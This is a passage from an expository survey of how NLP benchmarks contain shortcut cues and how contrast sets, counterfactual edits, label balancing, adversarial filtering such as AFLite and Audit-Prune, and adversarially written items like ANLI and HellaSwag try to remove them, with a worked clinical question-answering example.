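The test set has to be mirrored, but mirroring the training data as well can teach models new shortcuts. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on mirrored items too, it scored above chance again, which they attribute to patterns combining words in the claims and warrants. They prevented BERT from exploiting these patterns by making them differ between the training and test sets. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the benchmark, had already reported an attempt to add opposite claims to the training data. The models tested, which were simpler than BERT, did no better than guessing, probably because the opposing claims were almost identical.

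### Small edits that change the answer

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) extended paired testing to ten datasets. They recommend that dataset creators make small edits to test items, usually so that the right answer changes. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. In one item, a passage calls Tom "a dissolute alcoholic", and the model judges whether he is likely to drink every other night. The edited passage says instead that he "keeps very healthy habits".

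The editors worked without checking each edit against a model, because they wanted to test the task rather than the weaknesses of one system. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 items took 17 to 50 hours. The table shows the performance of strong models of the time on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
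| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| Quoref | Working out whom a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |
| DROP | Arithmetic and counting from a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0% |

The last column is the share of contrast sets in which the model got the original and every edit right. It can't be compared across datasets, because a BoolQ set has about five edits and an IMDb set has one.

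The edits could also have made the items harder to understand. People scored 93.9 on edited film reviews, almost the same as on the originals, but their score on Quoref fell from 95.2 to 88.4. Difficulty or unclear wording may explain part of the model's 15-point drop on Quoref, but little of its drop on film reviews. For DROP, the editors added reasoning steps to some questions, which makes them harder regardless of cues. The model still scored higher on those (67.5) than on questions whose edits changed the order of events (47.3), so the added steps were not the main problem.

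Edited items are not balanced on their own. If 80% of the original questions containing "any history of" have the answer "no", and every edit reverses the answer without changing the question, then 80% of the edited ones have the answer "yes". A model that follows the cue will score 80% on the originals and 20% on the edits. The drop is a useful sign of a shortcut, but a score on the edits alone can make a model look worse than guessing. Scoring originals and edits together, or scoring each original and its edits as a unit, avoids this.

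An edit can also introduce something the model has rarely seen. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* reports two tests of the word-overlap rule, in which RoBERTa-large correctly labeled 56.2% of the non-entailed items in HANS but 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailed items in MultiNLI. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passive sentences, so some of the errors on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar. Gardner and colleagues advise editors to stay close to what the original test covers. They also point out that, although failing a contrast set reveals a weakness, a model that passes one may still have weaknesses.

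### Rewriting the premise or the hypothesis

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit examples so that their labels changed, for training as well as testing. For each of 2,500 SNLI items, workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the two labels it didn't have, and in a separate task they rewrote the premise instead. The researchers told them to avoid unnecessary changes. Three other workers checked each result, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

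The two kinds of rewriting affected a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI very differently. Always predicting the most common label would score about 35% on each set.

| Test items | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original SNLI items | 69.0% |
| Premise rewritten, hypothesis unchanged | 15.4% |
| Hypothesis rewritten, premise unchanged | 53.2% |

The 15.4% follows almost exactly from the design. The classifier ignores the premise, so it gives a hypothesis the same label in the original item and both rewritten ones, and that label is right for exactly one of the three. The classifier got the original item wrong 31% of the time, and in those cases it gets one of the two rewritten items right. Its expected score on the rewritten items is therefore half of 31%, or 15.5%. Its average over all three items is 33.3%, the same as random guessing.

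When workers rewrote the hypothesis, the classifier still scored 53.2%. The workers were again writing a sentence to fit a label, and they evidently left some of the same cues as SNLI's first writers. It is therefore better to balance the part of an item that might give away the answer by keeping that part fixed and changing the other part. In a clinical benchmark, that means keeping the question and changing the record.

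The revised data was less useful for training. Although BERT got 64.6% of the items with rewritten premises right after training on a mixture of 8,300 original and revised items, compared with 44.6% after training on 8,300 original items, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that training on such revisions did not help models on other inference data and sometimes hurt their performance on difficult examples. The results for film reviews were better. Models trained on original and revised reviews almost always did better on product reviews, tweets and restaurant reviews than models trained on the same number of original reviews.

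Each revision cost 65 cents and each check 15 cents, and the whole study cost $10,778. That is affordable for a test set of a few thousand items, but editing by clinicians would cost much more.

### Label shares in biomedical question sets

Many biomedical yes/no datasets have unbalanced labels. On the recent BioASQ questions described earlier, always giving the most frequent answer scores 64.9%. PubMedQA contains questions about research abstracts, and its expert-labelled part is about 55% "yes", 34% "no" and 11% "maybe".

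Both benchmarks use macro F1 to keep this imbalance from inflating scores. For each answer, F1 combines how often the model is right when it predicts that answer with the share of items with that answer that it gets right. Macro F1 averages these scores across answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. A model that always predicts "yes" gets 55% accuracy on PubMedQA, but its F1 is 0.71 for "yes" and zero for "no" and "maybe", which gives a macro F1 of 0.24. On BioASQ, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used AUC, which is unaffected by how common each answer is.

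Measures such as macro F1 correct for label imbalance but not for cues. In the invented benchmark of 200 questions, the rule based on "any history of" has a macro F1 of 0.67, nearly the same as its accuracy of 68%, because the labels were already balanced.

MedHallu, a 2025 benchmark built from PubMedQA, has the same problem. Exactly half of its answers are correct, but the surface features that Namjoo and colleagues measured still help separate the correct answers, which people wrote, from the made-up ones, which a language model wrote. TruthfulQA's two-option version also has balanced labels and strong cues.

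### Negative items from a different process

MedHallu's cues arise because its positive and negative items come from different sources. Datasets with unanswerable questions run the same risk. For SQuAD 2.0, crowd workers wrote questions that look answerable from the passage but are not. A worker can write one by adding a negation to an answerable question or replacing a word with its opposite, much as SNLI's writers made contradictions. If many workers do so, a model can start to predict from the wording alone that a question has no answer. A baseline given only the questions can measure this, and it should be run on the answerable and unanswerable questions together.

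Unanswerable questions are even easier to spot when they have nothing to do with the patient's record. In *Almanac Copilot*, Zakka, Cho and colleagues (2025) made EHR-QA, a benchmark of 300 questions and tasks, to test a system that works with electronic health records. For most items, they gave a language model a patient's history and a template written by a physician, and had it fill in the template using only facts from the history. With a probability of 10%, they instead told it to write "a random medical question unrelated to" the history.

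Only the answerable questions follow physicians' templates, and only they are certain to mention things in the record. A model could therefore recognise most unanswerable questions by their style, or by searching the record for their main terms and finding nothing. This would leave untested much of what a physician would want to know, such as whether the model notices that the only stroke mentioned in the record was the patient's father's.

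The cue probably inflated the published results only slightly. Zakka and colleagues scored whether the system chose and used the right software tools, and the set has so few negative questions that a model treating every question as answerable would score only slightly lower. The cue would matter more if someone reused the set to measure how well models recognise missing information. emrQA's makers proposed filling templates with terms unrelated to the note, which would keep the style constant but could leave the same word-matching cue.

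A better way to make negatives is to use the same questions and choose records that come close to answering them. For "Has the patient had a stroke?", these invented extracts all contain the key word:

| Extract from the record | Answer |
|---|---|
| Admitted in 2019 with a left-sided stroke. | Yes |
| Father died of a stroke at 61. | No |
| Scan ordered for suspected stroke was normal; final diagnosis migraine. | No |

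The third extract leaves open whether the patient had a stroke at some other time, so the label is reliable only if someone has read the whole record. The benchmark also needs a "yes" record for each "no" record, and some of the "yes" records should contain words such as "father" and "suspected", for example by mentioning both a father's stroke and the patient's own. Otherwise these words become cues for "no".

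### How much balancing is possible

Making "father" and "suspected" uninformative leads to a more general question of which features to balance. In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner and colleagues argued that no single word should predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that the same reasoning applies to combinations of words, and that following it to the end would leave nothing to learn. They use a set of four short reviews:

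| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Balancing single words across labels is not enough to remove shortcuts. Suppose a dataset labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word is a cue. But a model can memorise the two-word phrases and learn that "very good" is always positive. It will then be wrong about "not very good", and it will have no basis for classifying "good" by itself.

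Balancing the phrases as well would require adding a copy of each of the four reviews with the opposite label, so "very good" would also appear as negative. Every phrase would then have both labels, and no model could learn anything about sentiment from the set. In general, if the longest text has *n* words, balancing all combinations of up to *n* words removes everything a model could use. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing could remove every false cue and keep enough of the real signal.

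They also argue that some of these correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume this. A model trained on data that makes happiness and unhappiness equally common after gifts would lack this default. They suggest training on more varied contexts, including sarcasm and negation, letting models decline to answer when the text is ambiguous, and relying less on large training sets. They accept that balancing removes some false cues and can help models generalise.

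Eisenstein, who leaves the choice of which correlations to remove to people who know the task, agrees that there is no reason in principle to single out individual words. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* offers one way to make that choice, with two questions about a feature:

- **Necessity:** how likely is the label to change if the feature is replaced with something else that fits?
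- **Sufficiency:** how likely is adding the feature to produce the label?

A film director's name is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive review, so a model should ignore it, and balancing the data can help. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction but not sufficient, so a model has to use it together with the rest of the sentence. Balancing the data for such a word does not make a model equally accurate with and without it, and the same paper reports that removing information about the word from the model's internal representation substantially lowers performance.

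The argument against complete balancing is convincing for training data but applies less to tests. Models don't need to learn the task from test items, and benchmark designers usually know which part of an item should not give away the answer. In the benchmark of patient records, they can balance everything in the question by pairing each question with two records that give opposite answers. The answer still depends on the combination of question and record, which is what the benchmark is meant to test. Shortcuts that use both parts, such as matching words between them, need separate tests.

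### Balanced tests and real disease rates

A balanced medical test set has a far higher share of positive cases than most clinics see. Suppose a model answers whether a record shows a certain disease, and it is right for 90% of patients with the disease and 90% of those without it. The table compares a balanced test set with a clinic where 2% of patients have the disease.

| | Balanced test | Clinic |
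|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| With the disease | 5,000 | 200 |
| Correct "yes" answers | 4,500 | 180 |
| False "yes" answers | 500 | 980 |
| Share of "yes" answers that are right | 90% | 16% |

The model's accuracy is 90% in both places, but in the clinic about five out of six "yes" answers are wrong. Always answering "no" would be 98% accurate there and of no use to anyone. Reporting the two 90% rates separately lets a hospital work out what to expect from its own patients:

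share of "yes" answers that are right = (s × d) / (s × d + (1 − t) × (1 − d)),

where *s* is the share of patients with the disease whom the model identifies, *t* is the share without it whom the model correctly clears, and *d* is how common the disease is.

A model trained on balanced data may also give probabilities that are too high for a clinic where the disease is rare. Suppose it gives a patient an 80% chance of having the disease, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 2% of the clinic's patients have the disease, multiplying those odds by 0.02/0.98 lowers the chance to about 7.5%. This correction assumes that patients with the disease are similar in the training data and the clinic, and that patients without it are too.

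That assumption is doubtful for carefully paired records. The "no" records in these pairs are chosen to closely resemble the "yes" records, such as those of patients whose doctors suspected a stroke and ruled it out. Most patients without a stroke have nothing in their records to suggest one, so a model will probably have a lower false-alarm rate in ordinary use than on the paired test. A hospital therefore also needs results from a random sample of its own records, which reflects how common the disease is among its patients.

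## Adversarial writing and automatic filtering

To balance a benchmark, its designers have to know which part of an item might give away the answer. They don't need to know this for adversarial filtering, which removes the items that simple or existing models find easy to predict, whatever the cue. In adversarial writing, people write items while a model tries to answer them, and the designers build the test from the items the model gets wrong. Both methods make a benchmark harder, but a model's correct answer alone doesn't show whether an item contains a cue or is just easy.

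### How AFLite works

The best-known filter is AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering". Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it for a common-sense benchmark, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on SNLI and other datasets. It has five steps:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the dataset and set those items aside. Use the model to turn every other item into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its text.
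2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the vectors of a random subset, and test it on the items outside the subset. Do this 64 times with different subsets.
3. Score each item by how often the classifiers that had not trained on it got it right.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as they score at least 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remaining items until too few of them reach 0.75 or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

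The score in step 3 is

score = correct held-out predictions / all held-out predictions.

For SNLI, each classifier trained on 50,000 of roughly 500,000 items, so in the first round a typical item was held out about 58 times. If 50 of those 58 predictions were right, the item's score would be 0.86 and AFLite could remove it. Each round removed up to 10,000 items. The vectors never change, so each round takes little compute.

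AFLite can find cues that nobody has thought of because it doesn't need a list of suspicious words. However, its vectors usually represent the whole item, including the premise, so an item can get a high score because the language model captured how the premise relates to the hypothesis. This could not happen with a hypothesis-only classifier.

### WinoGrande

WinoGrande is a large set of questions modelled on Winograd schemas. In the classic example, "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes it mean the suitcase. By 2019, models scored around 90% on a version of the original expert-written set. Sakaguchi and colleagues had crowd workers write 77,000 new questions in such pairs, and other workers approved 53,000. The researchers used 6,000 of these to train the model that makes the vectors AFLite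 uses for filtering. AFLite then cut the remaining 47,000 to 12,282.

One pair that AFLite removed was about a monkey who loved playing with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" or "dull". A model can answer by matching the positive word to the thing the monkey liked. Counting single words would miss this cue because it depends on a relation between words. Sakaguchi and colleagues also tried a filter based on pointwise mutual information between words and labels. They measured how far apart the vectors of items with different labels were, using a statistic that is zero when the two groups are alike. It was 2.53 before filtering, 2.42 after the word-based filter and 0.12 after AFLite. The measure favours AFLite because AFLite used the same vectors to choose what to remove.

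RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, and people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa scored at chance when given only the words near the blank. Sakaguchi and colleagues did not report RoBERTa's accuracy on the unfiltered questions, so these scores can't show how much of the difficulty came from the filter.

The training results suggest that AFLite removed more than cues. RoBERTa scored its 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, most of which AFLite had rejected. It stayed at chance when trained on only the 9,248 filtered training questions, but reached 74.7% when trained on 10,234 questions drawn from the larger set. RoBERTa evidently learned something from the rejected questions that worked on the filtered test. That could be common sense or cues that AFLite had failed to remove from the test.

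AFLite also removed one question from many twin pairs. Twins balance cues because nearly every word appears once with each answer, and removing one twin undoes this. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the filtered questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. The 2022 paper also reports that the UNICORN system had reached 91.2% on WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4, from 2023, at 87.5%.

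### SNLI before and after filtering

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, and filtered the development set in the same way. The table shows accuracy on each version for models trained on that version.

| | Original SNLI | Filtered SNLI | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 62.6% | 30.0 |
| BERT | 91.3% | 57.0% | 34.3 |
| ESIM+ELMo, an older model | 88.7% | 51.9% | 36.8 |
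| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% | 23.5 |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% | 10.3 |

The smaller training set explains little of this, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 randomly chosen items. Filtering lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI and a dataset derived from SQuAD from at least 90% to 66.2% on one and 77.7% on the other. Herlihy and Rudinger used AFLite to split MedNLI into easy and difficult items.

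People's scores fell too, and some of the labels that survived filtering are doubtful. AFLite kept one item with the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium", the hypothesis "A man giving a speech" and the label neutral, though many readers would call it entailed. A classifier can't reliably predict a questionable label, so AFLite gives such items low predictability scores and keeps them. Some of RoBERTa's 30-point drop therefore probably comes from labels that people also dispute.

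Filtered data seemed better for training. In a separate experiment, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 182,000 SNLI items kept after filtering and tested it on the non-entailed items of HANS, a set built so that the word-overlap rule fails.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI (550,000) | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
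| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The model trained on the filtered items, a third of the data, beat the one trained on everything. The constituent result varied a lot between runs, and the two models performed similarly on most of the other tests. Filtering therefore reduced reliance on the overlap rule in particular, even though AFLite was given no information about that rule.

### Machine-written wrong answers: SWAG and HellaSwag

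An earlier form of adversarial filtering replaces wrong answers and keeps every question. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used it in *SWAG* to make 113,000 multiple-choice questions from video captions. One question begins with a woman taking a seat at a piano on stage. The right ending, from the next caption, is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and a wrong ending is that she "is in the crowd, watching the dancers".

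A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. An ensemble of four simple classifiers learned to distinguish real endings from generated ones by their style, such as their length and choice of common words. When the ensemble correctly identified a generated ending, the software replaced it with one the ensemble misclassified, then retrained the ensemble on a new random split. The ensemble's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Finally, crowd workers checked the endings. People scored 88% on the resulting benchmark, and the best models scored below 60%.

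SWAG appeared in August 2018, and before the end of that year BERT had scored over 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated why:

| What BERT got from SWAG | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Captions and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with the words of each ending shuffled | 60.4% |

BERT had mostly learned to recognise the machine-written endings in SWAG. The committee of classifiers used to filter those endings was too weak to detect what gave them away, but a stronger filter alone would not have been enough. "HellaSwag" repeated the filtering with BERT in the committee's place. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, compared with 25% for guessing, because the old language model produced hardly any endings that could fool it. With endings from GPT, a better language model, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%.

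HellaSwag, the replacement for SWAG, used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It added how-to articles from WikiHow, with two-sentence endings. The aim was text that people would find ridiculous but models would not. Crowd workers also helped replace generated endings that sounded realistic, which made the questions easier for both BERT and people. People scored 95.6% on the 70,000 finished questions, BERT scored 47.3%, and the other models tested did worse.

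This design became a weakness once models could detect what people could. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis et al., 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in the validation set, which researchers normally use for testing. Gemini agreed with human checkers about as well as the checkers agreed with each other.

| Fault | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong options include something utterly implausible | 85.1% |
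| Wrong options contain bad grammar or typing errors | 68.6% |
| The right option contains bad grammar or typing errors | 24.1% |
| More than one option is right | 8.0% |

One wrong option recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car, which a reader can reject without seeing the question. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the questions or replaced them with filler text, about 68% of models' answers stayed the same. The models didn't need the questions to reach those answers, though they may still have used them when they were available. Length was also a cue. Llama 3.2 1B got 72% of the questions right when the correct ending was the longest and 59% otherwise.

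Chandak and colleagues trained a small model that got 87% of HellaSwag right from the options alone, which confirms that the filter no longer prevents this shortcut. The filter had made the generated endings hard for BERT to recognise, but they came from the first GPT, which produced much weaker text than later models do.

### Writing against a live model

*Adversarial NLI* (ANLI; Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used people as the adversary. Crowd workers received a passage and a label and wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would get wrong. They saw the model's prediction immediately and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. At least two other people had to confirm each item that fooled the model before it could enter the test set.

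After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new items and started again. Workers tried to fool BERT in the first round and versions of RoBERTa in the next two. The third round added news, fiction, speech and how-to texts to the Wikipedia passages. The table shows how often workers succeeded. It also shows how models trained on all three rounds and on older inference data scored on each round's test set, where guessing would score 33%.

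| Round | Model in the loop | Items that fooled it, after checks | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 57.4% | 73.8% | 49.7% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1% | 48.3% | 48.9% | 46.3% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, trained further | 8.6% | 43.5% | 44.4% | 42.8% |

The models became harder to fool. Workers needed an average of 3.4 tries per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the later ones. They also changed their methods. Reasoning about numbers and dates appeared in 38% of sampled first-round items but only 10% of third-round ones. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) explains that workers should settle on the kinds of reasoning that a particular model handles poorly, and that a model trained on the first round's items should get better at reasoning about numbers.

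Scores on the test sets depend on which model the workers were trying to fool. RoBERTa leads BERT by 16 points on the round written against BERT, but by less than a point on the two written against RoBERTa. On MultiNLI, its lead is about 5 points. Ranking models by the later rounds would therefore underrate RoBERTa.

The last column also shows that writing against a model doesn't keep cues out of the data. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI, so the old cues no longer worked. But a hypothesis-only model that had also trained on ANLI scored 43% to 50%, so the workers had left new ones. In the last two rounds, RoBERTa gained less than 3 points from seeing the passage. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the items, since training on ANLI alone was enough for RoBERTa to score 86% on MultiNLI. These scores are evidence about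 the method, but they don't show what models can do now, because much stronger ones have appeared since.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) used a randomised experiment to test whether adversarially written questions make better training data. They randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions to fool BERT, questions to fool another model, or questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages. Workers in the first two groups earned a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, on top of base pay of 75 cents for five questions.

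The researchers then trained RoBERTa on 11,330 questions of each kind. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on other benchmarks.

| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from writers trying to fool BERT | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| BioASQ | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
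| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial tests, including DROP, whose questions were also written to fool a model, but it usually hurt results elsewhere. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside benchmarks when trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones.

The middle column suggests that selecting for success is one reason, since a random sample of everything the adversarial writers produced, including their failures, was mostly better training data than the successes alone. This selection narrows the data. The set that fooled BERT had fewer questions about dates and people, probably because BERT answered those well, and more questions beginning with "what", so a model trained on it gets less practice with ordinary questions. Nie and colleagues found no such harm to scores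 on SNLI and MultiNLI, but they had mixed adversarial items with ordinary ones. The disadvantage also shrank in the randomised study when Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 ordinary questions to each training set.

### Audit-Prune

Unlike AFLite, which removes whatever is predictable, Audit-Prune, which Namjoo and colleagues published in September 2026, removes only what a short list of named features can predict. They designed it for benchmarks that pair a true answer with a false one, and used it on TruthfulQA with the six surface features from their audit, such as negation, hedging and length.

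The method fits a simple classifier to the features and then scores each pair:

score = Σ |w| × |d|

Here *d* is the difference between the true and false answers on one feature, in standard deviations, and *w* is the classifier's weight for that feature. The sum includes only features on which the pair follows the overall trend. For example, true answers in TruthfulQA tend to contain more negations. Suppose they also tend to be longer, and that negation has a weight of 1.0 and length a weight of 0.2. If a pair's true answer has more negations by 1.5 standard deviations and is longer by 1 standard deviation, the score is 1.0 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.7. If the false answer has the extra negations instead, negation adds nothing to the score.

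Audit-Prune removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and scores the remaining pairs again. It stops when the classifier's AUC on held-out pairs falls to a chosen limit, here 0.53. Then it restores any removed pairs, often 50 or more, that would keep the AUC within the limit. Pairs that go against the trend tend to stay and offset those that follow it. The filtered set still contains true answers that begin with "no", but the word is only a weak clue to which answer is true.

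This cut TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 and kept all 37 subject categories. The table compares the reduced set with sets of the same size produced by AFLite and by random removal. The last column shows how closely the ranking of 14 models on each reduced set matched their ranking on the full set, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Method | Pairs | Accuracy of the six features | AUC | Ranking match |
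|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 790 | 68.9% | 0.715 | 1 |
| Random removal | 476 | 69.2% | 0.715 | 0.945 |
| AFLite | 476 | 58.1% | 0.603 | 0.951 |
| Audit-Prune | 476 | 52.2% | 0.528 | 0.915 |

Audit-Prune's advantage over AFLite is partly built in, because the table reports results on the same six features that Audit-Prune was designed to neutralise. AFLite used general-purpose vectors and may have removed cues that these features don't capture. A fairer comparison would test features that neither method had used.

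The models' ranking stayed fairly similar after pruning. In a larger sample of 50 random subsets, 8% matched the full ranking less closely than the pruned set did, so most of the change could come from having fewer questions. But all 14 models were open and had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to leading models.

Namjoo and colleagues also used the pruned set to retrain the nine classifiers that had learned TruthfulQA's wording. Five did significantly better on the test pairs with reversed cues, and none changed significantly on ordinary factual questions. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0% on the reversed pairs, which is still below chance, compared with 24.2% after training on random subsets of the same size. The classifier that used only the six features still got every reversed pair wrong, because pruning had weakened the trend within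 TruthfulQA without changing its direction, and the reversed pairs were extreme.

### Pruning visual benchmarks with text-only models

Brown and colleagues also used their text-only test to decide which questions to remove from visual benchmarks. Their method removes batches of the questions that the trained text-only model predicts best and retrains the model after each batch, as AFLite does. They can also subtract what the model could predict before training, so that the method targets patterns in the test set rather than general knowledge.

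They judged the results by the gap between a model's scores with and without the video. A wider gap means more of the score depends on the video. LLaVA-Video-7B, trained on questions from VSI-Bench's templates, had a gap of 12.4 points on the full benchmark.

| VSI-Bench questions kept | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| All 5,130 | 12.4 |
| Random 46% | 12.2–12.4 |
| 46% chosen by automatic pruning within each question type | 14.1–14.7 |
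| 46% chosen by filters written by hand | 16.7 |

The hand-written filters used simple statistics, such as whether an object's size was close to the average for its kind. They lowered the model's score without video from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video from 57.1 to 48.7. Filters written by people who had studied the benchmark's cues therefore worked better than the automatic method. On MMMU, where Brown and colleagues had found few learnable patterns, removing 100 questions at random often changed the gap at least as much as pruning 100 did.

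### Objections to filtering

Removing items can create the opposite cue, as Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 about contradictions that contain "no". Suppose the word appears in 70 contradictions, 15 entailments and 15 neutral items. Deleting 55 of the contradictions would balance the labels, but deleting all 70 would make "no" evidence for the other two. Researchers usually address this by retraining the filter after each batch, so that it can detect when a word has stopped predicting the label or started to predict a different one. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining items, compared with 62.6% after repeated filtering.

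Retraining doesn't keep the rest of the dataset in proportion, however. SNLI had equal numbers of each label, but the filtered version has many more neutral items than contradictions, so the hypothesis-only score of 48.5% may come partly from guessing "neutral". The hand-written filters for VSI-Bench removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Because of this imbalance, Brown and colleagues released the filtered version as a separate test.

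Filters also discard sound items. AFLite removed an SNLI item whose premise describes a man smiling behind a food stand and whose hypothesis is "A man smiles." The item is correctly labelled, and a model should be able to answer it. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge this risk. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) accepts the concerns behind adversarial filtering but proposes addressing them directly. Its requirements for a benchmark include coverage of all the relevant features of language, consistent labels and enough items to detect real differences. Filtering can work against all three, because it removes whatever models already do well, keeps disputed labels and shrinks the test. For a model that gets 80% right, cutting the test from 790 to 476 pairs raises the standard error from 1.4 to 1.8 points.

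Narrower filters remove fewer good items. Audit-Prune's features don't capture an answer's meaning, so it can't remove a pair just because a model has learned the correct answer. But some of the 314 pairs it removed are probably good questions whose true answer happens to be a denial. Publishing the removed items, as Sakaguchi and colleagues did, lets others report scores on both sets.

A filtered test also depends on the model that filtered it. Le Bras and colleagues made versions of SNLI with different filters, which shows how much:

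| Model used for filtering | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 92.6% | 1.3 |
| An older model | 74.7% | 78.9% | 4.2 |
| BERT | 61.8% | 71.4% | 9.6 |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 62.6% | 5.6 |

RoBERTa always scored higher than BERT, and its lead was largest when BERT had been used to filter the data. Filtering SNLI with BERT still made it harder for RoBERTa, so a filter can affect models stronger than the one it uses. SWAG shows that this effect can end quickly. The HellaSwag and ANLI papers accept that their tests will become too easy and propose making new ones as models improve. This keeps a benchmark difficult but makes scores from different years hard to compare.

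Finally, a filter can't remove cues it can't detect. Audit-Prune's word lists are in English and its features cover only the answers, so it would miss giveaway words that aren't on the lists and cues that depend on the question and answer together. A stronger check would be to train a language model on the 476 pairs without their questions, as Chandak and colleagues did with the full set, though some of its score would come from facts learned in pretraining.
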